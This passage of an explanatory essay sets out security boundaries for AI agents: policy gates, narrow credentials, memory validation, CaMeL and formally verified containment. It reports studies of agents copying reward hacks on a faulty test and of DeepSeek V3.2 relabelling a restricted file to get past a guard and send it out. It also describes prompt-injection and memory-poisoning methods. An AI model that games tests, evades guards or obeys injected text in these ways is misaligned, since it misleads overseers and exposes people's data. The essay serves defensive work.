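The kernel is another shared foundation. Provos and colleagues assumed that the operating system beneath OpenSSH was secure, but noted in a footnote that this "does not always hold", because a bug in OpenBSD had let attackers run code inside the kernel. In 2022 a Linux flaw called Dirty Pipe let ordinary users overwrite files the kernel was supposed to protect.

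The proof of seL4 covers kernel bugs but not Spectre. It assumes that the hardware works correctly, and Klein and colleagues state that timing leaks are outside its scope. Spectre therefore did not contradict the proof, but anyone relying on an seL4 partition to keep a secret had to deal with timing separately.

Fisher and colleagues describe a comparison of proved and unproved software that shows where flaws can remain after a proof. In 2011 the computer scientist John Regehr reported 325 bugs that he had found in C compilers by giving them randomly generated programs. One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that it translates programs correctly. Its bugs were in a part that the proof did not cover and in the proof's description of the hardware. In six years of processor time, the tests found no errors in the code produced by the proved part, though they found such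 errors in the corresponding part of every other compiler.

### Was the design responsible?

Developers who rewrite a program may remove flaws as they reread it, whatever the new design. Rereading could explain much of the quadcopter's improvement, because the researchers rewrote about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines. It is a poor explanation for OpenSSH, where the team changed about 950 of 44,000 existing lines and added about 3,000. It also cannot explain why the red team could not disturb the helicopter's flight through its camera software, which the red team controlled completely and the engineers had not rewritten.

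Selection bias is harder to dismiss, because engineers are more likely to publish a successful redesign than an abandoned one, and they pick systems that suit their methods. Klein and colleagues say that their method works where the architecture can enforce the desired property, perhaps with a few small trusted components. These cases are good evidence that separation can work on such systems, but we can't use them to estimate how often it would work for software in general.

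Differences in overhead may explain why some designs spread and others did not. Splitting OpenSSH caused no significant slowdown. Its developers turned the feature on by default with version 3.3 in June 2002, as Slashdot's *OpenSSH Gets Even More Suspicious* reported, and it is now mandatory, according to OpenSSH's documentation. seL4 has spread more slowly in aircraft. Collins Aerospace (2025) announced an initial integration into its mission software eight years after the helicopter's flight.

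AI may change these costs. David Weston, who leads AI security at Microsoft, argued in August 2026 that defenders had relied on flaws being rare and expensive to find, and that this was no longer true because of AI. SiliconANGLE's *Safer software construction counters AI-driven threats* (2026) reports his view that faster patching still leaves attackers time to exploit flaws. He wants engineers to spend the time AI saves them on memory-safe languages and formal proofs.

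### From OpenSSH to the office agent

Most of the charity's system is ordinary software, so the results apply to it directly. Its developers could write the policy gate in Rust and run it as a separate process from the agent. The model would then be in much the same position as OpenSSH's child process, which reads everything that strangers send and must request anything sensitive. The model would not need to hold donors' bank details, just as the child process never holds the signing key.

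The analogy is weaker for requests that nobody can list in advance. OpenSSH follows a published protocol, so its developers could list every legitimate request and the order in which they should come. The charity can do this for receipts, but not for everything donors will write about bereavements, complaints and legacies. The helicopter's engineers added a verified program that kept it inside a permitted area, which they could define exactly with coordinates. No one can write an equally exact rule for whether a letter to a donor is misleading.

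Klein and colleagues also warn that their method helps less when the architecture changes while the system is running, or when safety depends on large trusted components. An AI agent may acquire new tools after its designers finish their analysis, and a second language model checking the agent's letters would be a very large trusted component.

There is no equivalent of Rust for prompt injection. A compiler can reject memory errors because they have an exact definition that does not depend on who wrote the program or why. Prompt injection has no such definition, because the same sentence, such as "please send my receipt to this new address", can be an ordinary request from a donor or an attack by a thief.

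## Which boundaries can be built around an AI agent, and how well have they worked?

Engineers can limit what an agent does after its model has followed instructions in a malicious email, even though they cannot write a compiler that rejects prompt injection. They have tried policy gates, narrow credentials, checks on what enters the agent's memory, and designs that separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. Each removes or narrows a path by which failures spread.

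### Where do failures cross in an agent?

Hossain and colleagues describe an agent as a loop. It takes in information, the model decides what to do, the framework acts, and the framework updates the agent's memory. If *o*ₜ is the new information at step *t* and *m*ₜ is the memory at that point, then

action at step *t* = *E*(*B*(*P*(*o*ₜ), *m*ₜ)).

*P* prepares the information for the model, *B* is the model's choice of action, and *E* carries it out. Each stage uses the previous stage's output, including any errors. Hossain and colleagues call an agent contained if every action it takes falls within a fixed set of permitted actions, whatever the model chooses. They compare an uncontained agent to an ordinary program running with the operating system's own privileges.

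Memory makes failures last. Suppose a stranger emails the charity's agent to say that a donor has a new email address, and the agent notes it. When the real donor asks for a receipt a month later, the agent still has that note, even though the hostile email is long gone. The leak probabilities calculated earlier for the office agent covered one email at a time, but with memory, each email can affect how the agent handles every later one.

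In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Brauchler judges such paths by the rule that developers can trust a model only as far as the least trustworthy input it receives. Once the charity's model has opened a stranger's email, its requests deserve no more trust than the stranger does. RAND says most real-world failures start in the "glue code" that joins the stages, not in the model, though it gives no figures.

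### Can bad behaviour spread between agents?

Companies increasingly run agents in teams, where one agent's output can become another's input. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how cheating spreads between agents this way. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy that test, so an honest agent had to fail it or report it. Working alone, one OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

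Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code its six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents were always honest. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. After three rounds, the share of cheats had risen from 11% to 30% when the honest agents stayed silent, but was 12% when they posted warnings about the faulty test.

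The comparison between neighbours does not by itself prove that one agent influenced another, because the cheating neighbours were not assigned at random. The team experiments are better evidence, because Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only its label.

In one of these experiments, detecting cheating did not stop it. An AI reviewer read the submissions and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the shared record. Of the 172 agents that saw it, 59 (34%) still cheated. A coupling boundary would have kept rejected work out of the record. The closest test of such a boundary is the group that saw only honest work, of which 4% cheated.

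Limiting what carried over from one task to the next also reduced cheating. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's written notes, the rate was 39%.

These results come from programming problems with a deliberate flaw, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The cheating did not carry over when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5, which Vaid tested only in smaller settings, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Choosing a different model may therefore prevent this failure, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model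 did.

### Gates and narrow credentials

A policy gate can apply fixed rules only to requests with a fixed form. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes a purchasing agent whose gate allows invoices up to $50,000 from approved suppliers and requires a person's approval above $10,000. If a hidden instruction makes the model request a payment of $1.2 million, the gate refuses because the amount is over the limit. The gate can check this because the request is a named action with a supplier and an amount. If the model wrote a sentence instead, another model would have to interpret it, and an attacker could mislead that one too. The model may extract an amount from an email, but the gate should check it against the organisation's own records.

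Hossain and colleagues tested a gate that controlled a simulated agent's requests. The gate had a list of permitted tools, a limit on the number of calls, and a rule that worked out which folder a file request pointed to before allowing it. All 100 forbidden requests succeeded without the gate and none succeeded with it. Each check took about 0.13 milliseconds. The experiment shows that the framework had not been checking requests and that a simple gate can check them. But the researchers wrote both the attacks and the rules, so it provides little evidence about how often a real organisation's rules would have gaps.

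Some frameworks look for attacks but do nothing when they find one. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) reports that five frameworks had a component that flagged prompt injections, while the software in charge of the agent merely logged the flag. The chance of stopping an attack is

*p*_d × *p*_e,

where *p*_d is the chance of detecting it and *p*_e is the chance that the framework acts on a detection. With *p*_e near zero, even a perfect detector is useless. Making the agent stop whenever a flag appeared cut the success rate of attacks from 48.3% to 10.8%. The rest depended on the detector, and with the model Grok-4 attacks still succeeded 47.3% of the time on one benchmark.

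Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* recommends that code, not the model, determine when an action needs human approval. Otherwise, an attacker who manipulates the model may also make it skip that step.

Narrow credentials apply the principle of least privilege to agents. Microsoft advises that an agent start with no permissions, receive each one only for the length of a task, and have an identity separate from its user's. O'Reilly suggests attaching permissions to single actions, because a general-purpose agent may summarise a document and then query company data. Brauchler would also withdraw powerful tools from a model once it has read untrusted text.

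At the charity, the framework could give the agent a credential that opens only the sender's own record and expires after ten minutes. The database would then reject any request from the model for another donor's record, even if the gate had a bug. However, both safeguards would fail if they relied on the same forged sender address.

A credential limits what an agent can read but not what it does with the information. If the agent writes and runs code, the charity also needs a sandbox. Lists of permitted destinations need maintenance. O'Reilly describes an attack in which researchers registered an expired web domain that was still on a company's trusted list.

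### Checking what enters memory

*AgentCanary* (2026), a set of security tests for agents, reports that false entries planted in memory misled most of the models tested, because many agents appear to trust whatever they retrieve.

Hossain and colleagues measured the harm in a simulated agent that decided claims for government benefits. The agent was built on LangChain, a widely used framework, and ran on a small model with 3 billion weights. It should have approved a claim if the household had more than two members and an income below $40,000. At the eleventh of 40 synthetic claims, the researchers planted one false policy note directed against low-income applicants from one region.

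In that region, wrongful denials rose to 88.9%. Every targeted decision after the note differed from the one in a clean run, a corruption rate of 1.000. The agent's overall accuracy fell from 90.8% to 55.8%.

Hossain and colleagues then added a validator, a short program that checks each entry before it reaches memory. It rejects entries from outside sources if they match known patterns for overriding policy or are not in the required data format. It also rejects entries from any source that match known patterns for denying a group of people. With the validator on, the corruption rate fell to 0.000 and accuracy rose to 96.7%. This accuracy was higher than in the clean runs, which shows how much the small model's results varied by chance.

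The attack also corrupted every targeted decision by two larger models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o, and adding the validator stopped it in both. However, the researchers ran each larger model only once per condition.

A more complicated eligibility rule made the damage harder to see. With GPT-4o-mini, overall accuracy fell only from 92.5% to 90.0%, while wrongful denials in the targeted region rose from 25% to 87.5%. Someone monitoring only the agent's accuracy would probably have missed the attack. With the validator in place, the corruption rate in this test was 0.167.

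The validator is only partly a structural safeguard. Its checks on source and format apply whatever the attacker writes, but it also relies on a list of known attack patterns, which Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that rewording could defeat. They did not measure how much each part contributed. They also prove that a policy gate and validated memory together prevent lasting harm from a single poisoned entry, but the proof assumes that the validator rejects every hostile entry, which a list of patterns cannot guarantee.

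Other proposals rely less on wording. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, recommends recording where each memory entry came from and how fresh it is. ElBendary (2026), in *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening*, proposes storing an agent's account of how it did a task only if the account matches independent logs of its actions. ElBendary notes that ordinary code can check structure but not meaning. The charity's framework could restrict facts from an email to fixed fields in the sender's own record. No stranger could then plant a general instruction or alter another donor's details, though a donor could still lie about herself.

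### What do agent frameworks provide by default?

Hossain and colleagues drew up six principles and audited three frameworks against them. Two raters scored each framework on each principle, using published security studies and the framework's documentation and source code.

| Principle | LangChain | AutoGPT | OpenAI Agents SDK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate between the model and its actions | Optional | Absent | Optional |
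| Credentials limited to the task | Optional | Absent | Optional |
| Checks on memory writes | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Checks wherever data passes between stages | Optional | Absent | Optional |
| Verified identity on messages between agents | Absent | Absent | Optional |
| Monitoring that can stop the agent | Optional | Optional | Optional |

None of the 18 entries is "on by default". A small charity with no security engineer would probably run the framework as supplied, so it may never use a safeguard that it has to configure. AutoGPT, the framework designed for the most independent agents, had the fewest safeguards.

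The raters checked whether each mechanism was present, not how good it was, and frameworks change quickly. The rating for memory checks in OpenAI's framework is also harsh, because the raters found that the framework has no built-in memory to protect. The experiments used only LangChain.

### Fixing the plan before reading the data

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed separating instructions from data by dividing an agent's work between two models. A privileged model plans the task and can request tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model without tools reads that text. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that builds on this idea.

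Suppose an employee tells the charity's agent to send donor 1042 a receipt for her last gift, using the address in her latest email. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the design with a similar example.

1. The privileged model sees only the employee's request and a description of the tools. It writes a plan in a restricted version of the programming language Python:

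```
email = latest_email(donor=1042)
address = quarantined_model("Find the address for the receipt",
                            email, type=EmailAddress)
gift = last_gift(donor=1042)
send_message(to=address, body=receipt(gift))
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan line by line. Nothing in the email can add a line, because the model that wrote the plan never reads the email.
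3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address, which the interpreter stores without showing it to the privileged model.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with the people allowed to read it. Values inherit the tags of whatever they came from. The gift comes from the donor database, so its permitted readers might be the staff and the donor's stored address. The new address carries a tag showing that it came from an outside email.
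5. Before sending the message, the interpreter applies a policy that the recipient must be a permitted reader of everything in it. The new address is not, so the interpreter refuses or asks the employee.

The tags are necessary because a fixed plan protects only the choice of actions. A thief who wrote the email could still supply his own address, and the unchanged plan would send him the receipt. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out this weakness in Willison's original proposal.

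Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *CaMeLoT* that CaMeL also cannot easily enforce a rule about the whole task, such as that every complaint must reach a manager before the agent finishes, because it applies its policies to one tool call at a time. Their extension checks the complete plan against such rules before running it. If the plan breaks a rule, the extension sends the privileged model a description of the violation so that the model can repair the plan.

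CaMeL suits tasks that begin with a trusted request, but most of the office agent's work begins with an email from outside. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that the two-model design cannot handle a task whose steps are specified in untrusted data. The charity could instead write one standing plan. The quarantined model would sort each email into one of four types, such as a receipt request or a complaint, and a fixed branch would handle each type. An attacker could still choose the branch, but a choice among four carries only log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information, too little to describe a new action. The plan would send anything unusual to a member of staff.

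### Does the protection carry over to a team of agents?

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed that a team of agents can be insecure even when every agent in it uses CaMeL. In the paper's example, a coordinator asks a database agent for information and includes a summary of it in a request to a messaging agent. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database. The database agent and the coordinator both handle this instruction as untrusted data, so it does not affect their plans. But the messaging agent treats everything from the coordinator as a trusted instruction. Its privileged model reads the planted text in the summary and adds a step to its plan that emails an outsider.

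Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because data becomes trusted simply by crossing from one agent to another. Their solution gives each request separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction channel, and the receiving agent's privileged model never receives the data channel.

Five models were tested on 949 attacks each. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with the two channels. Every attack that got past the individual CaMeL agents used boundary laundering.

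The final zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because the attacks were a fixed set and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without CaMeL, although larger contests have found successful attacks on every leading model tested. The design is a better reason for confidence, since it removes the path the remaining attacks used, but the interpreter has to track the tags correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their interpreter, like the original, can mark a value as trusted when untrusted data indirectly determined it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a formal language whose rules provably prevent this.

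### Two routes to zero violations

A written instruction is much easier to implement than an interpreter, and in one experiment it worked as well as a guard. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) simulated an agent that held a confidential file and had to choose a specialist to work on it. A specialist inside the organisation could do the job, but choosing one at another organisation usually earned more points. The file could leave the organisation only with approval or, in some scenarios, after an authorised removal of sensitive content. To tempt the agent, the experiment lowered the value of the internal specialist from 10 points to 2 and kept the outside specialist at 10.

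Each of six arrangements faced 96 scenarios with four families of model, or 384 episodes.

| Arrangement | Episodes with a violation | Tasks completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 46 | 86.5% |
| Short written rule | 27 | 90.9% |
| Detailed written rule | 0 | 95.1% |
| Detailed rule plus the file's original permission | 7 | 93.5% |
| Guard that checks the file's current label | 22 | 93.2% |
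| Guard that checks the file's original permission | 0 | 95.6% |

With the detailed written rule, the agents never tried to send the file out improperly. With the guard that checked the original permission, they tried in 51 episodes. The guard blocked every attempt, and in 44 of those episodes the agent then finished the task within the rules.

The absence of violations under the prompt shows only that these models complied on these tasks with this wording. Abdullah X puts the upper bound on the true violation rate at about 0.99%, assuming that future tasks resemble the tested ones. Two other results suggest that this assumption matters. Seven violations occurred when the prompt also stated the file's original permission. In a separate test that described the same tasks in different words, violations occurred in 1.7% of episodes under the detailed rule and in none under the guard. The experiment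 also included no attempts to deceive the models, so it does not show that a written rule would withstand prompt injection.

The guard let no forbidden actions through, which supports the claim that the system stops these actions even when the model chooses them. The best evidence for this claim is the guard's code, which anyone can read, and the 51 blocked attempts confirm that the code worked. The protection does not depend on any model behaving well. However, agents attempted a forbidden action in 13% of episodes, so a bug in the guard would matter much more than it would for agents that rarely tried.

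The guard also needs a permission record that the agent cannot change. The other guard relied on the file's current label, and in some scenarios an ordinary step such as relabelling could make a restricted file look shareable. All 22 violations under this guard occurred in the 96 episodes that used those scenarios. In one episode, DeepSeek V3.2 detected that the guard would block sending the file to the outside specialist, so it relabelled the file and sent it, though nobody had told it to look for a loophole. That model accounted for 18 of the 22 violations, and two of the four families had none. The charity would make the same mistake if its gate relied on a "verified address" box that the agent could tick.

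Only one agent in this experiment uses a model to make decisions, so the results provide evidence about guards and permissions but not about how groups of agents behave. The experiment also did not test the detailed rule and the guard together. Combining them would be the natural choice in practice, because the rule should reduce the number of attempts and the guard would stop the rest.

### How much usefulness do boundaries cost?

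How much a boundary reduces task completion varies widely with its design. In Abdullah X's experiment, agents completed 95.6% of tasks within the rules under the better guard, more than with no guard. Part of that gain arises because the measure excludes tasks completed by breaking the rules. If every agent that broke the rules also finished its task, about 98% of tasks were completed without a guard, so the guard reduced completion by around 3 percentage points. The reduction was small partly because the guard returned control to the agent after a block, so the agent could try another route.

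CaMeL reduces task completion more because it changes how the agent works. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on 112 industrial maintenance tasks with five models. Using CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points compared with undefended agents, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The separate data channel lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than 1 point for the two strongest models.

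Most of the failures happened because CaMeL sets its plan early. An ordinary agent that finds an incomplete record can search elsewhere, but a CaMeL agent can do this only if its plan already includes that branch. In some cases an agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for different ones, and the plan continued unchanged. Stronger models seem to anticipate more of these situations, so the failure rate may fall further. However, these tests ran without CaMeL's data policies, and a real deployment would need policies that block some actions.

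*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a larger loss in task completion on a standard set of 97 office, banking and travel tasks. An adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the tasks. SecureClaw, whose agent still decides each step as it goes, completed 59 and let few attacks through. Progent, which restricts an agent's tool permissions, also completed 59 but let through 20 more attacks than SecureClaw. SecureClaw's own developers made the comparison, and adapting CaMeL to their test may have lowered its score.

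Running two models also costs money. According to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), CaMeL used 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output text as an undefended agent on the median task. Staff also have to write the policies and approve the exceptions. Willison warns that people who receive too many requests for approval start agreeing to all of them. If the charity's gate sent 40 messages a day to a volunteer, it would soon provide much less protection than intended.

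### Are filters security boundaries?

Many developers rely mainly on filters, which are usually models trained to recognise hostile or harmful text. Brauchler argues that filters are not security boundaries, because they are statistical and attackers will eventually get past every one. Willison similarly argues that if a filter catches 99% of attacks, attackers will look for the 1% it misses.

The evidence mostly supports them. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a filter that had blocked every attack in a fixed set let 28% through once the attacks adapted to it, while some defences that restrict an agent's actions remained effective. In the graph of the office agent, a filter lowers only *a*, which a persistent attacker can raise again. Any firm limit on leaks therefore has to come from the later arrows.

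Filters are still useful because they stop many ordinary attacks with little effort and can catch the rude messages that the charity's gate would let through. For judgements with no exact rule, such as whether an email is a scam, O'Reilly accepts the need to rely on a model and recommends making the resulting actions reversible or subject to human review.

Some checks on input do act as boundaries. Brauchler recommends letting only simple types of data cross from an untrusted model to a trusted one, such as a number or a choice from a fixed list. Such a check does not have to recognise an attack, because a gift date cannot contain an instruction. The date could still be wrong, so the charity would need to compare it with its own records.

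*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) predicts that separating instructions from data, limiting privileges and controlling where information flows would eliminate a large share of attacks on agents. The prediction is based on case studies of past attacks and depends on solving several open problems. One is how to produce a policy that gives the agent only the access it needs for each task, and how to verify that the policy is correct.

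## What can be proved about a boundary around an AI?

The office agent's policy gate is a short, ordinary program, so engineers can try to prove mathematically that it refuses every forbidden request, including requests nobody has thought of. The gate that Hossain and colleagues tested refused all 100 forbidden requests, but by the rule of three, a gate that let through 3% of such requests could have produced the same result. A proof leaves no such margin of error, but it applies to a mathematical description of the gate and depends on assumptions about everything around the gate.

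### A model that can request anything

In *Containment Verification*, Royce Moon and Lav Varshney prove that an agent framework is safe without assuming anything about the model's behaviour. They use Dafny, a programming language whose verifier tries to prove that a program meets the conditions its author has written down. Their program represents the language model as a havoc oracle, a procedure that contains no code and specifies only the type of value it returns. The verifier therefore has to consider every value of that type.

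The type is a fixed list of the actions that the framework offers. For the charity, it might have three entries:

- read the next email;
- look up a donor, given a donor number;
- send a message, given an address and a text.

A model under an attacker's control can request any of these, in any order, with any donor number, address or text. So can a model far more capable than today's, or one that has learned to deceive its developers. The proof holds for all three models because it covers every possible request.

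### The theorem and its two conditions

Moon and Varshney describe a framework as a machine that moves from one state to another. In state *s*, the AI requests an action *a*. The machine produces an event *e*, such as a message leaving the building, and moves to a new state *s*′. If the machine refuses the request, the event has no outside effect. A policy Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′) is a rule that each step either satisfies or violates.

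The proof uses two such machines. The abstract model is a short description of how the framework ought to behave, and the concrete model describes how the real program operates. The theorem requires two conditions:

- Abstract safety: every step of the abstract model obeys its policy, whatever sequence of actions the AI requests.
- Refinement: the two models start in matching states. From matching states, whenever the concrete model takes a step, the abstract model can take a step for the same action that produces a matching event and leads to a matching state. If the abstract step obeys its policy, the concrete step obeys its own.

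When both conditions hold, every step of the concrete model obeys the concrete policy, for every sequence of requests.

The proof is by induction. The models match at the start. Suppose they still match after *i* steps, and the AI then requests an action. When the concrete model takes a step, refinement guarantees that the abstract model has a matching step for the same action. That abstract step satisfies the abstract policy, because abstract safety covers every sequence of actions, whatever the AI's reasons for choosing them. Refinement also guarantees that the concrete step then satisfies the concrete policy. The models finish the step in matching states, so the same argument applies to the next request.

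Induction also keeps the proof to a manageable size. An agent with three tools that each accept 1,000 inputs can make 3,000 different requests at each step, and about 6 × 10³⁴ different sequences of ten requests. Testers could never try them all, but with induction the proof only has to cover a single step from an arbitrary pair of matching states.

### Proving the charity's rule

Suppose the charity wants to prove one rule, that messages go only to approved addresses. Let *K* be the set of approved addresses, which does not change while the agent runs. Let *S* be the set of addresses that have received messages, which starts empty. When the AI requests a message to address *r*, the abstract model

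- sends the message and adds *r* to *S*, if *r* is in *K*;
- does nothing, if *r* is not in *K*.

Reading an email or looking up a donor doesn't change *S*. Abstract safety is easy to check because only one branch sends anything, and it runs only when *r* is in *K*. *S* contains no unapproved addresses at the start, and each step either leaves *S* unchanged or adds a member of *K*, so *S* never contains an unapproved address.

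Refinement takes more work because real programs are more complicated. The charity's program might store approved addresses in a database table, queue outgoing messages and retry failed deliveries. Engineers have to show that each of these operations matches something the abstract model allows. If the program accepted two addresses separated by a comma but checked only the first, the AI could put a donor's address before the comma and a thief's after it, and the program would send the message to both. The abstract model has no step that sends a message to the thief, so the attempt to prove refinement would fail and expose the bug, which a tester would have found only by thinking to try a comma.

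Moon and Varshney carried out such a proof for PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines that they verified with four types of action. Their policy let an agent read files only in one folder, use only approved tools and take only a limited number of steps. The rule about tools has the same form as the charity's rule about addresses. AI models wrote the specifications and proofs for two example agents, and Dafny accepted all of them. Moon and Varshney have not yet shown that the method works on larger frameworks with dozens of types of action.

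The charity's rule is weaker than its original gate. If every donor's address is in *K*, the rule lets the agent send one donor's record to another donor. To prevent this, the state would have to include which record the agent has opened, and the policy would have to compare the recipient with that record. The theorem allows such a policy because Π can refer to the state.

### The trusted base

The proof removes the AI, its instructions and its training from the trusted base. For the charity, these parts would remain:

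- The policy, including the list of approved addresses.
- The definitions that match the real program's states and events with those of the abstract model. If they record only the first recipient of each message, the proof will succeed despite the comma bug.
- The code that turns the AI's text into one of the permitted actions.
- The Dafny verifier, and the compiler that translates the verified program into Python.
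- The assumption that every outside effect the agent can cause passes through the checked interface. Moon and Varshney call this effect exclusivity.

Effect exclusivity is the hardest of these to establish. If the agent can open a network connection directly, it can send donor records to a stranger without producing the event "message sent". The records would leak even though the theorem was still true. A bug beneath the framework could have the same result. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw disclosed in April 2026, which could give an attacker greater privileges and had gone unnoticed for nearly a decade. They therefore recommend running a verified framework inside a sandbox.

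How much the guarantee rules out also depends on which actions are on the list. If one of them is "run this command", the AI can do almost anything with it, so a proof that the framework permits only listed actions rules out little. Designers get a stronger guarantee from a short list of specific actions.

Finally, the concrete model is itself a description, and it leaves out timing, hardware faults and what happens when several operations run at once, so no proof covers these aspects of the running Python program. Moon and Varshney also tested the compiled program with a mixture of permitted and forbidden requests. It recorded only permitted events, but this result doesn't rule out failures under conditions they didn't test.

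### When a proof protects nothing

A specification can be so weak that any program satisfies it. To catch such specifications, Moon and Varshney ran three checks on each one before the final proof. Its code had to be well formed, verification had to fail when they removed the substance of the proof, and verification had to fail when an AI inserted a plausible mistake.

One specification passed all three checks but left an effect unmonitored. It was written for an agent that answers questions from documents. The agent was supposed to read only approved documents, and it kept a list of those it had read. The template for writing policies had no place for this list, but it had a list of tool calls and a rule that every entry must be an approved tool. In one version of the experiment, the AI that wrote the specification had access to the agent's code. It did not count reading a document as a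 tool call, so it left the list of tool calls empty. The rule then held automatically, because an empty list contains no unapproved tools. Dafny accepted the proof even though it did not cover which documents the agent read.

In the other version, the AI could not see the code. It recorded document reading under "tool calls", so it proved the intended rule under the wrong name. Hiding the code helped in this case, but Moon and Varshney did not design that step to catch missing effects. They propose also checking that each list in a policy can acquire entries.

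That check would catch a list that is always empty, but not one that is incomplete. If the charity let its agent send text messages and logged them separately, the set *S* would still fill with approved email addresses and the proof would succeed, even though the agent could text donor records to anyone.

### Two boundaries

In McCann's general account of this problem, every system that acts on the world has an expressiveness boundary, which encloses everything it can do, and a governance boundary, which encloses everything its rules cover. A capability outside the rules is a risk, like the web browser that leaked data in his example. He calls a rule with no matching capability "theatre". In the same example, a filter checks the agent's emails for credit card numbers, although the agent has no access to card data.

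Different teams usually set the two boundaries, and each new tool enlarges what an agent can do, so the boundaries diverge. McCann wants systems in which they coincide. Every effect must pass through the rules (effect exclusivity), and the permitted operations must be sufficient for the system's work.

He argues that no method of judging programs by their behaviour can achieve this in general, and bases the argument on a theorem Henry Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has that property.

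Suppose, for example, that an algorithm could always tell whether a program will ever email the donor list to a stranger. Take any program *P* that cannot send email, and write a new program that runs *P* and then emails the list to a stranger. The new program sends the email only if *P* finishes, so using the algorithm on it would show whether *P* ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program, so the email-checking algorithm cannot exist.

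McCann proposes separating computation from effects. A program may compute anything, but it can act only by submitting a structured request, such as "send this text to this address". Every request passes through a single boundary, like the charity's policy gate, which approves or rejects it. The boundary does not have to predict what the program will do, so Rice's theorem does not apply. Databases and operating systems already work similarly. McCann reports that a companion paper contains 454 computer-checked theorems about such a design.

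### How much does Rice's theorem rule out?

McCann works for Mashin, a company in this business, so he has a commercial interest in showing that the alternatives cannot work. The design he recommends is sound, but Rice's theorem rules out less than he suggests.

The theorem rules out an algorithm that gives the right answer for every program, but not one that sometimes answers "don't know" and treats that as a refusal. The Rust compiler works much like this, rejecting some harmless programs because it cannot show that they are free of memory errors. McCann says approximate methods must produce missed violations, false alarms or both. A conservative method accepts false alarms so that it misses no violations, so undecidability does not mean that some risk must remain.

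Another way around the theorem is to have the program's author supply a proof. In proof-carrying code, a program comes with a proof that it obeys a policy, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. This doesn't require an algorithm that can judge every program, because the computer rejects any program without a valid proof.

Rice's theorem also concerns programs in general, but the charity has only one gate, and engineers can prove properties of a particular program, as Moon and Varshney did. McCann himself acknowledges that the theorem need not apply to restricted languages, and that agents with a limited number of steps are decidable in principle, though checking every combination would take far too long.

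He also calculates that if a monitor covers 99% of the paths by which a system can act, the chance that at least one of *n* actions escapes it is 1 − 0.99^*n*, or 63% after 100 actions. This treats each action as a random choice among all the paths. The figure is therefore a poor estimate both for an agent doing routine work, which may only use the same few monitored tools, and for an attacker, who will look for an unmonitored path and use it immediately. Still, one missed path can be enough for an action to escape the monitor.

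McCann's stronger objection to content filters, which does not rely on Rice's theorem, is that nobody has an exact definition of "harmful" or "misleading" for an algorithm to apply. Separating effects from computation makes it possible to enforce a rule about where a message goes without defining either term.

He adds that designers must build in the separation from the start, because no add-on library can provide it. The OpenSSH split suggests that a later redesign can be done without much work, since its developers changed only a small part of the existing code.

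### Which rules can a gate enforce?

A gate can wait until a program requests a forbidden action and then refuse it, which requires no prediction. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out the limits of this approach. He considered monitors that watch a program one step at a time and stop it just before it breaks a rule. Such a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

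- Each run of the program obeys or breaks the rule on its own, without comparison to other possible runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can put it right.
- Any run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call these rules safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. Schneider's example forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read", and in the second it blocks any message. The charity's original gate works similarly, with one state for each donor record the agent might have open and one for when no record is open.

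The conditions sort the charity's possible rules as follows:

| Rule | Can a gate enforce it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Messages go only to approved addresses | Yes | The gate can refuse each forbidden request |
| The agent opens only one donor's record per task | Yes | The gate can remember which record is open |
| Every donor eventually gets a receipt | No | However long the delay, the receipt could still come |
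| Every donor gets a receipt within 24 hours | No | The gate cannot stop the clock |
| Messages to volunteers reveal nothing about gifts | Not exactly | The answer depends on what the agent would have written if the gifts had been different |

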